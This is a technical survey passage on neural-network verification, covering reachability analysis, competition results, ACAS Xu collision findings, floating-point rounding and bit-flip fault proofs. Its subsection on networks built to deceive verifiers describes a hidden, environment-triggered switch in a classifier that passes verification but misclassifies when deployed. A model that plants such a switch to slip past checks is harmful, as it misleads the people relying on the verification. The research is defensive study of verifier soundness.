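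A tool can avoid accumulation altogether if it has an invariant set that contains the initial states and excludes the unsafe ones, like the interval in the first section's example. *Barrier functions* describe such sets by a formula, and the tool then has to check only one step. Finding the set is the hard part, and Fink and colleagues describe this as an open research problem for large non-linear networks.

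### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

*Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* doesn't propagate a shape. It computes a number V(x, t) for every state x and time t, which tells how close to the unsafe set the system can get before the horizon T. For a fixed controller,

V(x, t) = min l(ξ(s)), over all times s from t to T and all allowed disturbances

where ξ(s) is the state at time s, and l is the distance to the unsafe set, counted as negative inside it. The states with V ≤ 0 are exactly those from which some disturbance can drive the system into the unsafe set. The computation starts at the end of the horizon, where V(x, T) = l(x), and works backwards in time on a fixed grid of states.

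Apart from numerical error, this gives the true set rather than an enclosure. The drawback is the size of the grid. With 100 points per axis, three state variables need a million points, six need a trillion, and the twelve that describe a quadcopter need 10²⁴, which no computer can store.

*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* compares the grid method with NNV 2.0, the star-set tool from the previous section. The test system was a simulated rover with three state variables, steered by a network with two hidden layers of 128 neurons. The rover could misjudge its position by up to 0.5 m along each axis and its heading by up to 0.1 radians. Both methods computed the set of states from which the rover might hit an obstacle.

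NNV's set had 1.9 times the volume of the grid method's set for a horizon of 0.5 seconds, 2.4 times for 1 second and 3.2 times for 2.5 seconds. NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, while the grid method took under half a minute on a graphics processor. NNV drew a box around its sets at every step, as its documentation recommends. Without the boxes, the ratio at 1 second fell to 2.0, but the number of sets grew exponentially and the computation became infeasible for longer horizons. The problem had three variables, a size at which grids work well, so the comparison favours the grid method in that respect.

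The same work verified a controller that keeps a taxiing aircraft on a runway by using a network to estimate the aircraft's position from camera images. The controller was safe for 20 seconds if the assumed error bounds covered 99.68% of the errors observed on test images. When the bounds were widened to cover 99.7%, it was no longer safe, though other settings of the same controller were. So even an exact reachable set did not cover the remaining 0.3% of cases.

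### Working from both ends

The FABRIC strategy of Akinwande and colleagues divides a long horizon between forward and backward analysis. It computes forward enclosures for the first F steps from the initial states, then backward enclosures for B steps from the unsafe set. The system is safe if no forward enclosure overlaps the unsafe set and the last forward enclosure doesn't overlap any backward enclosure.

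A proof that the system reaches a goal must show that the last forward enclosure lies entirely within a set of states that are certain to reach that goal. The backward analysis must compute an inner approximation of this set, because an overestimate could make the proof unsound.

The researchers compared FABRIC with forward analysis alone on three systems, using three sizes of network for each. On a simple car model with 50 steps, only three of them analysed backward, FABRIC was 4 to 7 times faster at proving that the car avoids the unsafe set. On an easier system, a cart stabilised by a rotating weight, it took about three times as long as forward analysis. For a rotating rigid body with six state variables, it was 1.7 times faster at proving avoidance but slower at proving that the body reaches its goal. A single forward run answers both questions, but FABRIC needs a separate run for each.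 With both runs counted, FABRIC was still 2 to 4 times faster for the car but took about twice as long for the rigid body.

### What current tools can verify

ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition, has a category for systems with neural network controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of four tools on 12 benchmarks. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, CROWN-Reach combines linear relaxation with Taylor models, JuliaReach combines zonotopes with Taylor models, and immrax uses intervals and polytopes.

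| System | State variables | Horizon (control steps) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 s (50) | proved by all four tools |
| Cart with rotating weight, three controllers | 4 | 20 s (20) or 5 s (10) | proved for all three |
| Simple car model | 4 | 10 s (50) | proved by three tools |
| Aircraft climb advice | 3, plus last advice | 10 s (10) | proved for slower initial descents, violated for faster ones |
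| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 s (20) | proved by three tools, violated in immrax's version |
| Double pendulum, two controllers | 4 | 1 s (20) or 0.4 s (20) | one proved, one violated |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 s (20) | violated |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 s (30) | proved by three tools |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s (50) | proved by two tools |
| Robot navigation, two controllers | 4 | 6 s (30) | proved for both |
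| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s (40) | unsolved |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 10 s (500) | proved by one tool, for a smaller initial set |

The controllers have at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, far smaller than the largest networks that tools can verify in isolation. Many of the initial sets are also small. For example, the car model has to travel about ten units, but the proof covers only starting points in a square with sides of 0.05.

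The two hardest benchmarks have only four state variables each. In the balancing benchmark, the controller acts every 0.02 seconds, and Sasaki and colleagues suggest that these frequent steps make the enclosures too loose. CORA succeeded only when each initial range was cut to 40% of its width, which leaves less than 3% of the original volume. In the spacecraft docking benchmark, simulated runs looked stable while CORA's enclosure blew up. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the safety condition, a non-linear speed limit that depends on the distance to the other craft. JuliaReach proved the condition when the range of initial velocities was halved.

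The choice of method made a large difference on the quadrotor. CORA verified it in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach split the initial set into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach worked only on an initial set one hundredth as wide in each direction.

Training can make a controller easier to verify. CORA needed 412 seconds for a navigation controller trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and 2.3 seconds for one trained with a method that uses whole sets of states.

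The pendulum result depends on whether the model has the network act at intervals or continuously. Three tools proved the property for a model in which the network updates its command every 0.05 seconds. The immrax developers used a model in which it acts continuously, and found a run that violates the property. A proof for one of these models therefore doesn't carry over to a machine that behaves like the other.

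Progress between 2025 and 2026 was mostly in speed. The benchmarks were the same, and the returning tools solved essentially the same problems. NNV, one of the five tools in the *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025), did not take part in 2026.

### The ACAS Xu case

ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft mentioned in the previous section, shows how many ways an aircraft can still be unsafe after something has been proved about its network. Its designers first stored its advice in a table of more than 2 GB. Researchers then compressed an early version of the table into the 45 networks, which take up less than 3 MB. Each network receives the distance to an intruding aircraft, two angles and both aircraft's speeds, and scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn left or right. The previous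 advice and the time until the aircraft are at the same altitude determine which network runs.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, checked ten properties of these networks. Each property applied to between 1 and 45 networks, for a total of 171 checks. They proved the property in 130 checks, found a counterexample in 36 and ran out of time in 5. One property, proved for all 42 networks it applied to, is that a network never reports "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed.

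Of the 36 counterexamples, 35 concerned a single property about distant, slow intruders. The researchers judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice. The other counterexample confirmed a discrepancy with the original table, to be fixed by retraining.

All these properties concern a single run of one network. A proof that the network will advise a turn doesn't show that the turn comes early enough, or that later advice won't reverse it. Katz and colleagues left open whether an aircraft that follows the advice avoids collisions.

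Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, studied that question under ideal conditions. The sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed every piece of advice immediately and exactly, and the intruder flew straight at a constant speed. Each encounter began with the two aircraft more than 60,760 feet (about ten nautical miles) apart and counted as unsafe if they came within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation.

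Bak and Tran worked backwards from the unsafe states, which they divided into about 1.27 million cells. They also modified the system so that it rounds the state to a grid before running the network. The network then has only finitely many possible inputs, so a tool can run it on each one. If a backward path reached a valid starting state, they replayed the encounter on the original system without rounding. If the original system was safe in that encounter, they made the grid finer and tried again.

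They expected to prove the system safe, but usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the original system collided too. In one encounter, a fast intruder approached a slow aircraft, and the system advised a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but it was too late. In another, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back, causing a collision. In a third, the angle to the intruder jumped from −180° to 180° a few seconds before the collision, and the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn.

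Random simulation rarely finds these cases. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters each, the number earlier researchers had used to evaluate the system. When both aircraft were at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 unsafe encounters on average. When the vertical separation changed, the average was 0.07, so most batches contained none. Every unsafe encounter in the simulations involved an aircraft flying slower than 453 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 964 feet per second.

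Bak and Tran proved safety for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second by checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. The proof applies only to the system with rounding, and only to positions at one-second intervals. An operator could add the rounding to the real system, but the advice would be slightly worse. The collisions occurred with the prototype networks and don't show that the original table is unsafe.

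### Verifying a small controller instead of the large planner

If enclosures grow too quickly for large networks, the large network can be kept out of the loop that has to be verified. Nath, Yin and Chou (2025) do this in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*. Generative planners produce a path for a robot from inputs such as images or text. They often have millions of parameters, but the researchers report that closed-loop verification works only for networks of a few hundred neurons. When they tried it on a planner with three hidden layers of 256 neurons, the enclosure grew without limit although the actual paths stayed bounded.

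The method takes a path from the planner and keeps it fixed. A separate *tracking controller*, with fewer than 100 neurons, steers the robot along the path and corrects deviations. The tool uses symbolic analysis to enclose the motion of the robot and controller over the entire path. If the enclosure avoids all obstacles and ends inside the goal region, the path is added to a library. During operation, the planner generates a new path, and the robot instead follows the most similar path in the library.

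For a simulated quadcopter with 12 state variables, the tool took 36 minutes to certify a path of 100 steps, or five seconds of flight. In a simpler two-dimensional version, 78.5% of 126 sampled paths were safe when executed directly, and 94.4% were safe with the tracking controller. Under the model, the certified paths are safe from every state in the chosen initial set. The gain from certification was largest when the planner was a general vision-language model. Even with the tracking controller, only 16% of that planner's 50 sampled paths were safe, so the benefit came mostly from discarding bad paths.

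A *fallback controller* instead lets the main controller act freely until the system comes close to danger, then takes over. Hamilton–Jacobi analysis provides one. If the control is free to vary, V also gives the command that moves the system away from the unsafe set fastest, and using that command whenever V approaches 0 keeps the system safe. This requires accurate knowledge of the state and few enough variables for a grid. The fallback must also be verified. When Nath and colleagues tested a learned safety filter whose conditions had been enforced only on sampled states, 46.4% of 1,000 runs stayed safe.

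These approaches prove nothing about the large planner. The library guarantees that the robot will follow a safe path, but that path may differ from the planner's desired path. Nath and colleagues bound this difference for systems without disturbances. If the planner has a chance p of producing a path close enough to the desired one, a library built from C samples contains such a path with probability at least 1 − e^(−pC), provided that every path that close can be certified. If p is 1%, 300 samples give a probability of at least 95%. A planner that produces very varied paths has a smaller p and needs a larger library.

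The safety proof depends on the model of the robot, the limits on disturbances, the positions of the obstacles and the assumption that the robot starts inside the certified set. In some experiments the model was a neural network trained on simulated motion, so the proof covered the network's predictions and not the equations used in the simulation. A wheeled robot stayed within the computed enclosure in two hardware demonstrations, which supports the model for those two runs.

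## Can a tool report "verified" and be wrong?

A tool can report "verified" and be wrong for several reasons. The soundness proofs for the methods in the last two sections assume that networks compute with exact real numbers. Computers round most results, so a tool can compute a bound that is slightly too tight, and a network in use can produce an output that the exact network never would. Verification tools are also large programs that contain ordinary bugs.

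### Rounding and the order of additions

Neural networks usually run in *floating-point arithmetic*, which stores each value as a fixed number of binary digits multiplied by a power of two. The 32-bit format, called single precision, keeps 24 significant binary digits. It can store every whole number up to 2²⁴ (16,777,216), but only even numbers just above that. When an exact result falls between two storable numbers, the computer rounds it.

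Take a = 1, b = 2²⁴ and c = −2²⁴. In single precision,

(a + b) + c = 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ = 0

a + (b + c) = 1 + 0 = 1

The 1 disappears from the first sum because the computer can't store 16,777,217 and rounds it down to 16,777,216. In the 64-bit format, double precision, both sums equal 1. The effect is smaller with more ordinary numbers. In double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the sixteenth decimal place.

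Suppose a safety property requires this sum to be at least 0.5. The exact sum is 1, so a proof that the property holds for real numbers is correct. But a single-precision program that adds from left to right outputs 0, which violates the property.

There are more than 34 million ways to add ten numbers, and a neuron often adds hundreds or thousands of products. Programmers rarely choose the order. It depends on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the program handles at once. On parallel hardware, it can change from one run to the next.

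*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of soundness. A *theoretically sound* verifier correctly bounds the output the network would produce in exact arithmetic, while a *practically sound* verifier bounds every output the deployed program can produce. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic helps only with theoretical soundness, unless the deployed network uses exact arithmetic too.

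### Networks built to deceive verifiers

Jia and Rinard (2020) and Zombori and colleagues (2021) showed early on that verifiers could certify networks wrongly. According to Szász and colleagues, Jia and Rinard's attack works only if the verifier and the deployed network use different precisions. Zombori and colleagues exploited numerical errors in the verifier's mixed-integer programming solver. Szász and colleagues later tried that attack on eight verifier configurations, and it succeeded against three, all of which rely on some form of optimisation.

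Their own study is about the difference between the exact network and the deployed one. They hid a switch in a handwritten-digit classifier that had been trained to resist small pixel changes. The switch changes the classifier's predictions in certain computing environments. Two versions of it respond to precision and three to the order of additions. The network classified 98.11% of test images correctly with the switch off and 0.11% with it on.

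The researchers ran the three order-dependent versions in eight environments, covering every combination of two software libraries, two kinds of processor and two batch sizes. One version misbehaved in five environments, another in one, and the last in none. With PyTorch on a graphics processor, the first version misclassified nearly all images when it received them one at a time but worked normally with batches of ten.

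They then ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on the networks using 100 images. A practically sound verifier should not have certified any of these images. All ten configurations failed this test on the precision switch and on the hardest order-dependent switch. Six failed on the intermediate order-dependent switch, and none failed on the easiest. The researchers attributed the four successes on the intermediate switch to luck, perhaps because those tools compute wider intervals.

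No tested environment triggered the hardest switch, so that result needs some caution. These networks were also deliberately designed to fail. In an ordinary network, rounding usually changes the output very little, so it matters only when the output is close to the limit. But the attack is realistic when a network comes from an outside supplier, because a supplier who knows the customer's hardware could deliver a network that passes verification and misbehaves in use.

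### How competitions settle disagreements

At VNN-COMP, nobody knows the right answer to most problems in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply an input, and the organisers run the network on it. If the output violates the property, they penalise every tool that answered "proved", and one such penalty cancels fifteen correct answers. If no tool supplies a valid counterexample, the "proved" answers stand, so a false proof can earn full points.

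In 2023, the verifier Marabou reported that it had proved every property in the vision transformer set, and no participant could falsify any of them. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the result later turned out to be unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver.

In the regular sets of 2026, Ladner and colleagues recorded errors for eight of the 13 tools: 955 for Agate, 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum, 14 for SuperSimple, 10 for ACT, 2 for SobolBox, and one each for CORA and the winner, α,β-CROWN. These totals include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. Agate's developer, for example, reports that a last-minute bug corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT answered 963 of the 1,080 text-classifier problems correctly but scored zero on that set because it also received 86 penalties.

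A tool can also prove the wrong property. The competition's older file format for properties had no well-defined syntax, so each team wrote its own software to read it, and the tools differed subtly in what they accepted. A new version, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and comes with software for reading it.

Rounding also affects how the competition checks counterexamples. In 2025, its organisers found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the competition twice, once with no tolerance and once accepting counterexamples that missed a violation by up to 10⁻⁶. The second scoring accepted more counterexamples and so rejected more proofs.

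| Tool (2025, regular sets) | Proofs accepted with no tolerance | Fewer accepted with tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,493 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,382 | 12 |
| SobolBox | 1,122 | 382 |
| PyRAT | 1,074 | 2 |
| CORA | 926 | 18 |
| nnenum | 810 | 0 |
| NNV | 747 | 19 |

Excluding SobolBox, whose "proved" answers rest on sampling, the tolerance affected 51 of 6,432 proofs, or 0.8%, so differences of a millionth rarely decided the outcome on these problems.

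The 51 proofs aren't necessarily wrong. A tolerance relaxes the property, so one tool can correctly prove the original version while another finds a counterexample to the relaxed one. For 2026, the organisers required the input to satisfy its limits exactly and ran every counterexample in one fixed software environment. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample overturns other tools' proofs. If the output violates it only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool that found the counterexample still earns full points, but the other tools keep their points too. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference run also rounds, so a borderline case could come out differently elsewhere.

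### Tests with known answers

Some test sets contain problems whose answers are known. Manino's networks, which encode logical formulas, include 50 true properties and 50 false ones. Tsao and Talbot (2026), in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, ran several verifiers on nine of these problems after switching off the quick search for counterexamples that many tools try first. On a CPU, α,β-CROWN reported two false properties as proved. On a GPU it made one of these errors, and PyRAT made both.

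α,β-CROWN had made no errors on the full set at the 2025 competition, where it combined the quick search with a mixed-integer solver. A good search can hide a defect in the proof method, because the tool never reaches the proof once it has found a counterexample. Manino's networks are also unusually sensitive to rounding. A counterexample has to keep the second output at or below 0, and it can do so only by making it exactly 0, which leaves no margin. Tsao and Talbot attribute the errors to rounding, though their experiment does not separate it from other programming faults.

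Zhou and colleagues planted counterexamples in more conventional classifiers. They trained 26 networks to give a wrong answer at chosen points and correct answers at nearby ones, so that the usual searches would miss the chosen points. They kept the 206 planted counterexamples that a stronger search could not find. They also mixed in ordinary problems so that developers could not assume every property was false. The tests exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

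The 2026 competition included 60 problems of this kind, which the α,β-CROWN team proposed. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples, proved 14 properties, and received a penalty for its answer to the remaining problem, its only one in the regular sets. NeuralSAT received eight penalties. PyRAT received none but left 39 problems undecided. Passing such a test doesn't prove that a tool is sound.

Developers can also test a tool while it runs. ACT runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the results lie within the bounds it computed. A result outside the bounds reveals an error, but an error can go undetected if none of the samples trigger it.

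### Outward rounding

A tool can account for its own rounding by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. In the example, a tool that adds from left to right in single precision encloses 1 + 2²⁴ between 16,777,216 and 16,777,218. Subtracting 2²⁴ gives the interval [0, 2], which contains both the exact sum and the deployed program's output of 0.

If the tool adds b and c first, nothing needs rounding and it gets the interval [1, 1], which contains the exact sum but not the 0. Szász and colleagues prove that outward rounding always encloses the exact sum, and that it encloses the deployed result if the tool adds in the same order as the program. They also prove that if the program may use any order, some sums have possible results outside the tool's interval.

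PyRAT offers outward rounding on CPUs but not on GPUs, where it relies on PyTorch, which gives no control over the direction of rounding. DeepZ and DeepPoly, two older tools based on zonotopes and linear bounds, also account for rounding errors, but they are incomplete. Extensions of these tools reach completeness by calling a mixed-integer solver, which can lose the guarantee against rounding errors. Tsao and Talbot tested one such solver, Gurobi, on a system of six equations. Three of the six values Gurobi returned lay outside the ranges that a rigorous solver had computed for the closest solution, though by less than 10⁻¹³.

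Tsao and Talbot's own tool, JET, combines outward rounding with case splitting on both kinds of processor, which makes it slower. With five minutes per problem, JET solved two of the nine problems, PyRAT's rounding-safe mode solved one, and NeuralSAT, which lacks protection against rounding errors, solved eight. Some of the difference probably comes from JET's use of plain intervals, which are looser than the bounds in other tools.

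### Analysing the program that will run

A tool must analyse the arithmetic that the deployed network uses if its proof is to cover that network. Szász and colleagues show that interval bounds are practically sound if the program always adds in the same order and the tool matches its order, precision and rounding rule exactly. The proof then covers only that computing environment, so a new library, processor or batch size may require a new one. Fixing the order may also rule out some of the parallel computation that makes networks fast.

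If the order of the additions can vary, the tool has to cover the worst order. Sorting the numbers by size does not reliably find it, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding it is NP-hard. Textbook error analysis gives a limit on the error that is easier to compute and holds for every order. It is roughly the number of additions times the relative rounding error times the sum of the numbers' absolute values. For the example this is about 4, which widens the exact answer of 1 to a range from −3 to 5, too wide to prove much. The limit is much tighter when large terms don't cancel.

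Another option is *fixed-point arithmetic*, which stores numbers as whole multiples of a fixed step. Additions are then exact in any order as long as no result exceeds the storage range, and the remaining rounding errors have a known bound. The network has to run in that format, though, which may reduce its accuracy.

As of 2025, Szász and colleagues knew of no verifier that was sound for deployments where the order of operations varies, and did not propose one. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) is one later paper on the problem.

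### Proof certificates

A tool that reports a violation can supply the input that causes it, and anyone can check that input by running the network. A "proved" answer can also be checked if the tool produces a *proof certificate*, a record of each case and the arithmetic that rules out a counterexample there. A separate program checks this record.

For the earlier network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1, a certificate that y never exceeds 1 needs two cases. If x ≥ 0, then y = x, so y > 1 would contradict x ≤ 1. If x ≤ 0, then y = −x, so y > 1 would contradict x ≥ −1. The checker confirms that the cases cover the whole input range and that each contradiction follows. Since it doesn't have to search for the proof, it can be a small program and use exact fractions to avoid rounding.

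A valid certificate protects against bugs and rounding errors in the verifier. Users still have to trust the checker and the translation of the network and property into formulas. Certificates can become very long, since hard problems require many cases. And a certificate about the exact network doesn't account for the order in which the deployed program adds numbers.

Omri Isac and colleagues published a verifier that produces proofs of its results in 2022, and NeuralSAT's developers have since published work on generating and checking such proofs. Zhou and colleagues note that these methods are tied to particular verifiers, so they can't check the answers of most other tools. VNN-COMP did not require certificates in 2026, and its organisers describe requiring them as a longer-term goal.

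## Can faults in a network's stored weights be bounded by proof?

The verification methods described so far treat a network's weights as fixed and let its inputs vary. But a memory fault can change a weight after verification, and the proof doesn't cover the changed network. To cover such faults, a tool has to prove the property for every damaged version of the network that the fault model allows. Researchers can do this for small networks if a fault changes only one weight.

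### What one bit flip does to a weight

Developers often *quantise* a network to save memory, replacing each weight with a small whole number that the computer multiplies by a step size shared across the layer. With 8 bits, the number lies between −128 and 127. Computers usually store it in *two's complement*, a format in which the leftmost bit counts for −128 and the others for 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

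In this format 85 is 01010101, because 64 + 16 + 4 + 1 = 85. Flipping the leftmost bit gives 11010101, which is −128 + 85 = −43. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to show how one flip can turn a large positive weight negative. The other seven flips turn 85 into 21, 117, 69, 93, 81, 87 or 84. *SANAI* (2026), a proposal for protecting weights with error-correcting codes, gives the general rule that a flip in position j, counting from 0 at the right, changes the stored number by 2ʲ.

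Weights in 32-bit floating-point format can change far more. Flipping a single exponent bit can turn 0.078125 into about 2.7 × 10³⁷. Zhang and colleagues therefore focus on quantised networks. They argue that attackers can almost always compromise floating-point networks, so attacks and tests are more informative than proofs for these networks.

They also give a 4-bit network in which one flip changes the class. After quantisation it computes

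h₁ = ReLU(−0.7x₁ − 0.3x₂), h₂ = ReLU(0.3x₁ + 0.7x₂)

y₁ = −h₁, y₂ = (6/7)h₁ − (1/7)h₂

and picks the class with the larger output. For the input (1, 1), the hidden neurons output 0 and 1, so y₁ = 0 and y₂ = −1/7, and the network picks class 1. The last weight, −1/7, is the whole number −1 times a step size of 1/7. In 4-bit two's complement, −1 is 1111. Flipping the leftmost bit gives 0111, or 7, so the weight becomes 1. Now y₂ = 1 and the network picks class 2. Flipping any of the other three bits gives −5, −3 or −2, which keeps y₂ negative and leaves the class unchanged.

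### Checking every fault separately

Zhang and colleagues built a tool called BFAVerifier ("BFA" stands for "bit-flip attack"). Its fault model limits how many of the network's parameters (weights and added constants) a fault can change and how many bits can flip in each. By default a fault changes one parameter, and the experiments allow up to 1, 2 or 4 flipped bits in it. The tool attempts to prove that the network picks the same class for every input in a given region, whichever allowed fault occurs.

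The limit of one parameter is based on the claim that current attack tools can typically cause only a single flip. This limit has the same weakness as a disturbance limit taken from test records, because a better tool or a worse accident could exceed it.

The obvious method is to build each damaged network and run an ordinary verifier on it. An 8-bit parameter has 8 damaged values if one bit can flip, 36 if up to two can, and 162 if up to four can. For a network with 129,900 parameters, allowing up to four flips in any one parameter gives about 21 million damaged networks. Allowing one flip in each of two parameters gives about 540 billion.

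### Intervals for the damaged weight

BFAVerifier saves time by checking many faults together. It replaces one parameter at a time with an interval containing all the values a fault could give it. For a parameter of 85 and a single bit flip, this interval would be [−43, 117], which contains 161 whole numbers, although a flip can produce only eight of them. To reduce this excess, the tool splits the interval by sign, which here leaves −43 and the interval [21, 117].

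In the 4-bit example, the damaged weight is either in [−5, −1] or equal to 7, in units of 1/7. For the input (1, 1), the interval gives a y₂ between −5/7 and −1/7, which is below y₁ = 0, so one calculation proves three of the four flips safe. The value 7 gives y₂ = 1, which is above y₁, so the tool cannot prove the weight safe.

In a deeper network, the tool must carry this uncertainty through the remaining layers. It uses an abstract domain called SymPoly, which extends the linear bounds of the older tool DeepPoly. The new part is the product of an uncertain weight and an uncertain neuron. Suppose the neuron's output h is at least 0 and lies between linear functions L and U, and the weight w lies between p and q. Then

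- if p ≥ 0, pL ≤ wh ≤ qU
- if q ≤ 0, pU ≤ wh ≤ qL
- if p < 0 < q, pU ≤ wh ≤ qU

The last case doesn't use L, so its bounds are looser, which is why the tool splits intervals by sign. If an interval is still too wide for a proof, the tool halves it and tries again, down to single values if necessary. This stage ends with a list of parameters the tool could not prove safe. If the list is empty, the network is proven safe against every fault in the fault model.

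### The exact step

If some parameters remain, BFAVerifier translates the question into a mixed-integer program. Each possible damaged value gets a switch that is either 0 or 1. For the weight stored as −1 in the example, the constraint is

w = −1 + 8d₁ − 4d₂ − 2d₃ − d₄

so turning on one switch gives 7, −5, −3 or −2. Exactly one switch can be on among all the remaining parameters. The solver then looks for an input and a fault that together change the class. Unlike the intervals, the switches allow only values that a flip can produce.

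For ReLU networks, the two stages together are sound and complete in exact arithmetic. The first stage also accounts for floating-point rounding. The second relies on Gurobi, which returned slightly wrong values in the rounding tests in the previous section. The tool has no exact encoding for the smooth activation functions sigmoid and tanh, and uses only the first stage for them.

### How much the tool proved

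Zhang and colleagues tested networks that classify handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, with 30 to 5,120 hidden neurons and 4 or 8 bits per parameter. They also tested 8-bit versions of retrained ACAS Xu networks. They switched to these because DeepPoly could prove few of the properties on the originals, even without faults. Every property they tested held before any fault.

The first stage, the interval method, was faster than checking every fault separately when both were run on a sample of parameters from each digit network. For 8-bit networks, it took about 15 GPU hours instead of 488, roughly 30 times faster. For 4-bit networks, which have fewer possible flips, it was about 5 times faster. Depending on the setting, it cleared between 95% and 99% of the sampled parameters, including every one that the slower method cleared and a few more.

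The networks with 5,120 hidden neurons appear only in this comparison. It covers a sample of 1,110 of their roughly 6 million parameters, so it doesn't prove that any of these networks is safe as a whole. The largest network with published results for all parameters has 500 hidden neurons.

The table below shows the results of the full analysis, which had a time limit of one hour per task. Each task combines a network, an input region or property, and a maximum number of flips.

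| Networks | Parameters | Tasks | Proved | Harmful fault found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 6 layers of 50 neurons | 13,000 | 165 | 14 | 133 | 18 |
| Small digit networks, 8 bits, exact image, one flip | 8,280 to 52,460 | 120 | 51 | 69 | 0 |
| Digits, 3 layers of 100, ReLU | 109,700 | 360 | 316 | 10 | 34 |
| Digits, 5 layers of 100, ReLU | 129,900 | 360 | 296 | 10 | 54 |
| Digits, 3 layers of 100, sigmoid | 109,700 | 360 | 347 | – | 13 |
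| Digits, 3 layers of 100, tanh | 109,700 | 360 | 311 | – | 49 |

The row for small digit networks covers one of 18 settings. The tool settled all 2,160 tasks on these networks, but a task also counts as settled if the tool finds a harmful fault. It found one in more than half of the tasks in the setting shown.

The tool proved only 8% of the ACAS Xu properties, although the first stage cleared at least 98% of the parameters for every property. To prove a property, the tool must show that every parameter is safe, and in a network with 13,000 parameters, 26 might still be unsafe if even 0.2% are not cleared. The ACAS Xu properties also cover wide ranges of distance and speed, which probably makes them easier to break than the label of one image.

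Zhang and colleagues observe that larger networks appear more robust, but their small networks don't follow this pattern consistently. In the setting shown, the tool proved all 20 tasks for a network with three layers of 50 neurons, but found a harmful flip in all 20 for one with five layers of 50. In the larger ReLU networks, the undecided tasks all came from the widest input regions, where each pixel could change by up to 4 grey levels. When the solver had four hours instead of one, it settled more of these tasks, mostly by proving them.

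An incomplete proof can still be useful. If the tool verifies all but a few parameters, an operator can protect those few in hardware, and the proof then covers single faults in the rest. Zhang and colleagues give 0.01% of the parameters as an example of how many might need protection. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) notes, however, that error-correcting memory, one such protection, typically can't repair several bit flips at once.

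### Why uncertain weights make the problem harder

When only the inputs vary, the network multiplies each unknown by a known weight, so all the constraints are linear once a tool has fixed which ReLU neurons are on. If the weights vary too, the network multiplies unknowns by each other. This happens even for a single known input x, because the output of two neurons in a row, w₂ × ReLU(w₁x), contains the product w₁w₂. Each further layer can add another factor.

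Proving that a ReLU network is safe over all allowed inputs is *co-NP-complete*. This means it is among the hardest problems for which a computer can quickly check a short proof that the answer is "no", such as an input that violates the property. In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Adrian Wurm shows that proving safety becomes *∀ℝ-complete* if every parameter can also take any value in its own range. The class ∀ℝ ("for all real numbers") contains problems that amount to asking whether a statement about polynomials holds for all real values of its variables. The complementary class, ∃ℝ, contains problems that amount to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution.

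Researchers believe that ∀ℝ is larger than co-NP, partly because a counterexample may have no short exact description. For example, the equation w² = 2 has only irrational solutions, whereas linear constraints with rational coefficients have a rational solution of manageable length if they have any solution.

The proof builds networks that encode equations. With the input fixed at 1, a connection with weight a followed by one with weight b produces the output ab, and requiring this output to be 1 gives the equation ab = 1. Requiring two neurons' outputs to add up to a third's gives a + b = c. Earlier work had shown that deciding whether a system of such equations has a solution within given ranges is ∃ℝ-complete. In the safety version, the final output adds up how far each equation is from holding, so it stays above 0 for all allowed weights exactly when the system has no solution.

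The hardness result still holds if the allowed weight ranges narrow as the number of parameters grows. In a network without ReLU, questions about inputs are easy, but deciding whether some allowed weights can produce a given output is still ∃ℝ-complete.

Developers therefore can't simply add uncertain weights to the mixed-integer programs that current tools use. Wurm shows that no such encoding of reasonable size works for every case unless ∃ℝ equals NP. This matters most for analogue chips, where every weight is off by a small, unknown amount.

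### Bit flips are a finite list

BFAVerifier can still use a mixed-integer program because a bit flip changes a weight to one of a few known values rather than any number in a range. A proposed counterexample can be checked by flipping the listed bits and running the network once. Zhang and colleagues show that the problem is therefore NP-complete, as hard as finding a bad input for an undamaged network. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) proves that ordinary verification remains NP-complete even when a network stores and computes its values with a fixed number of bits.

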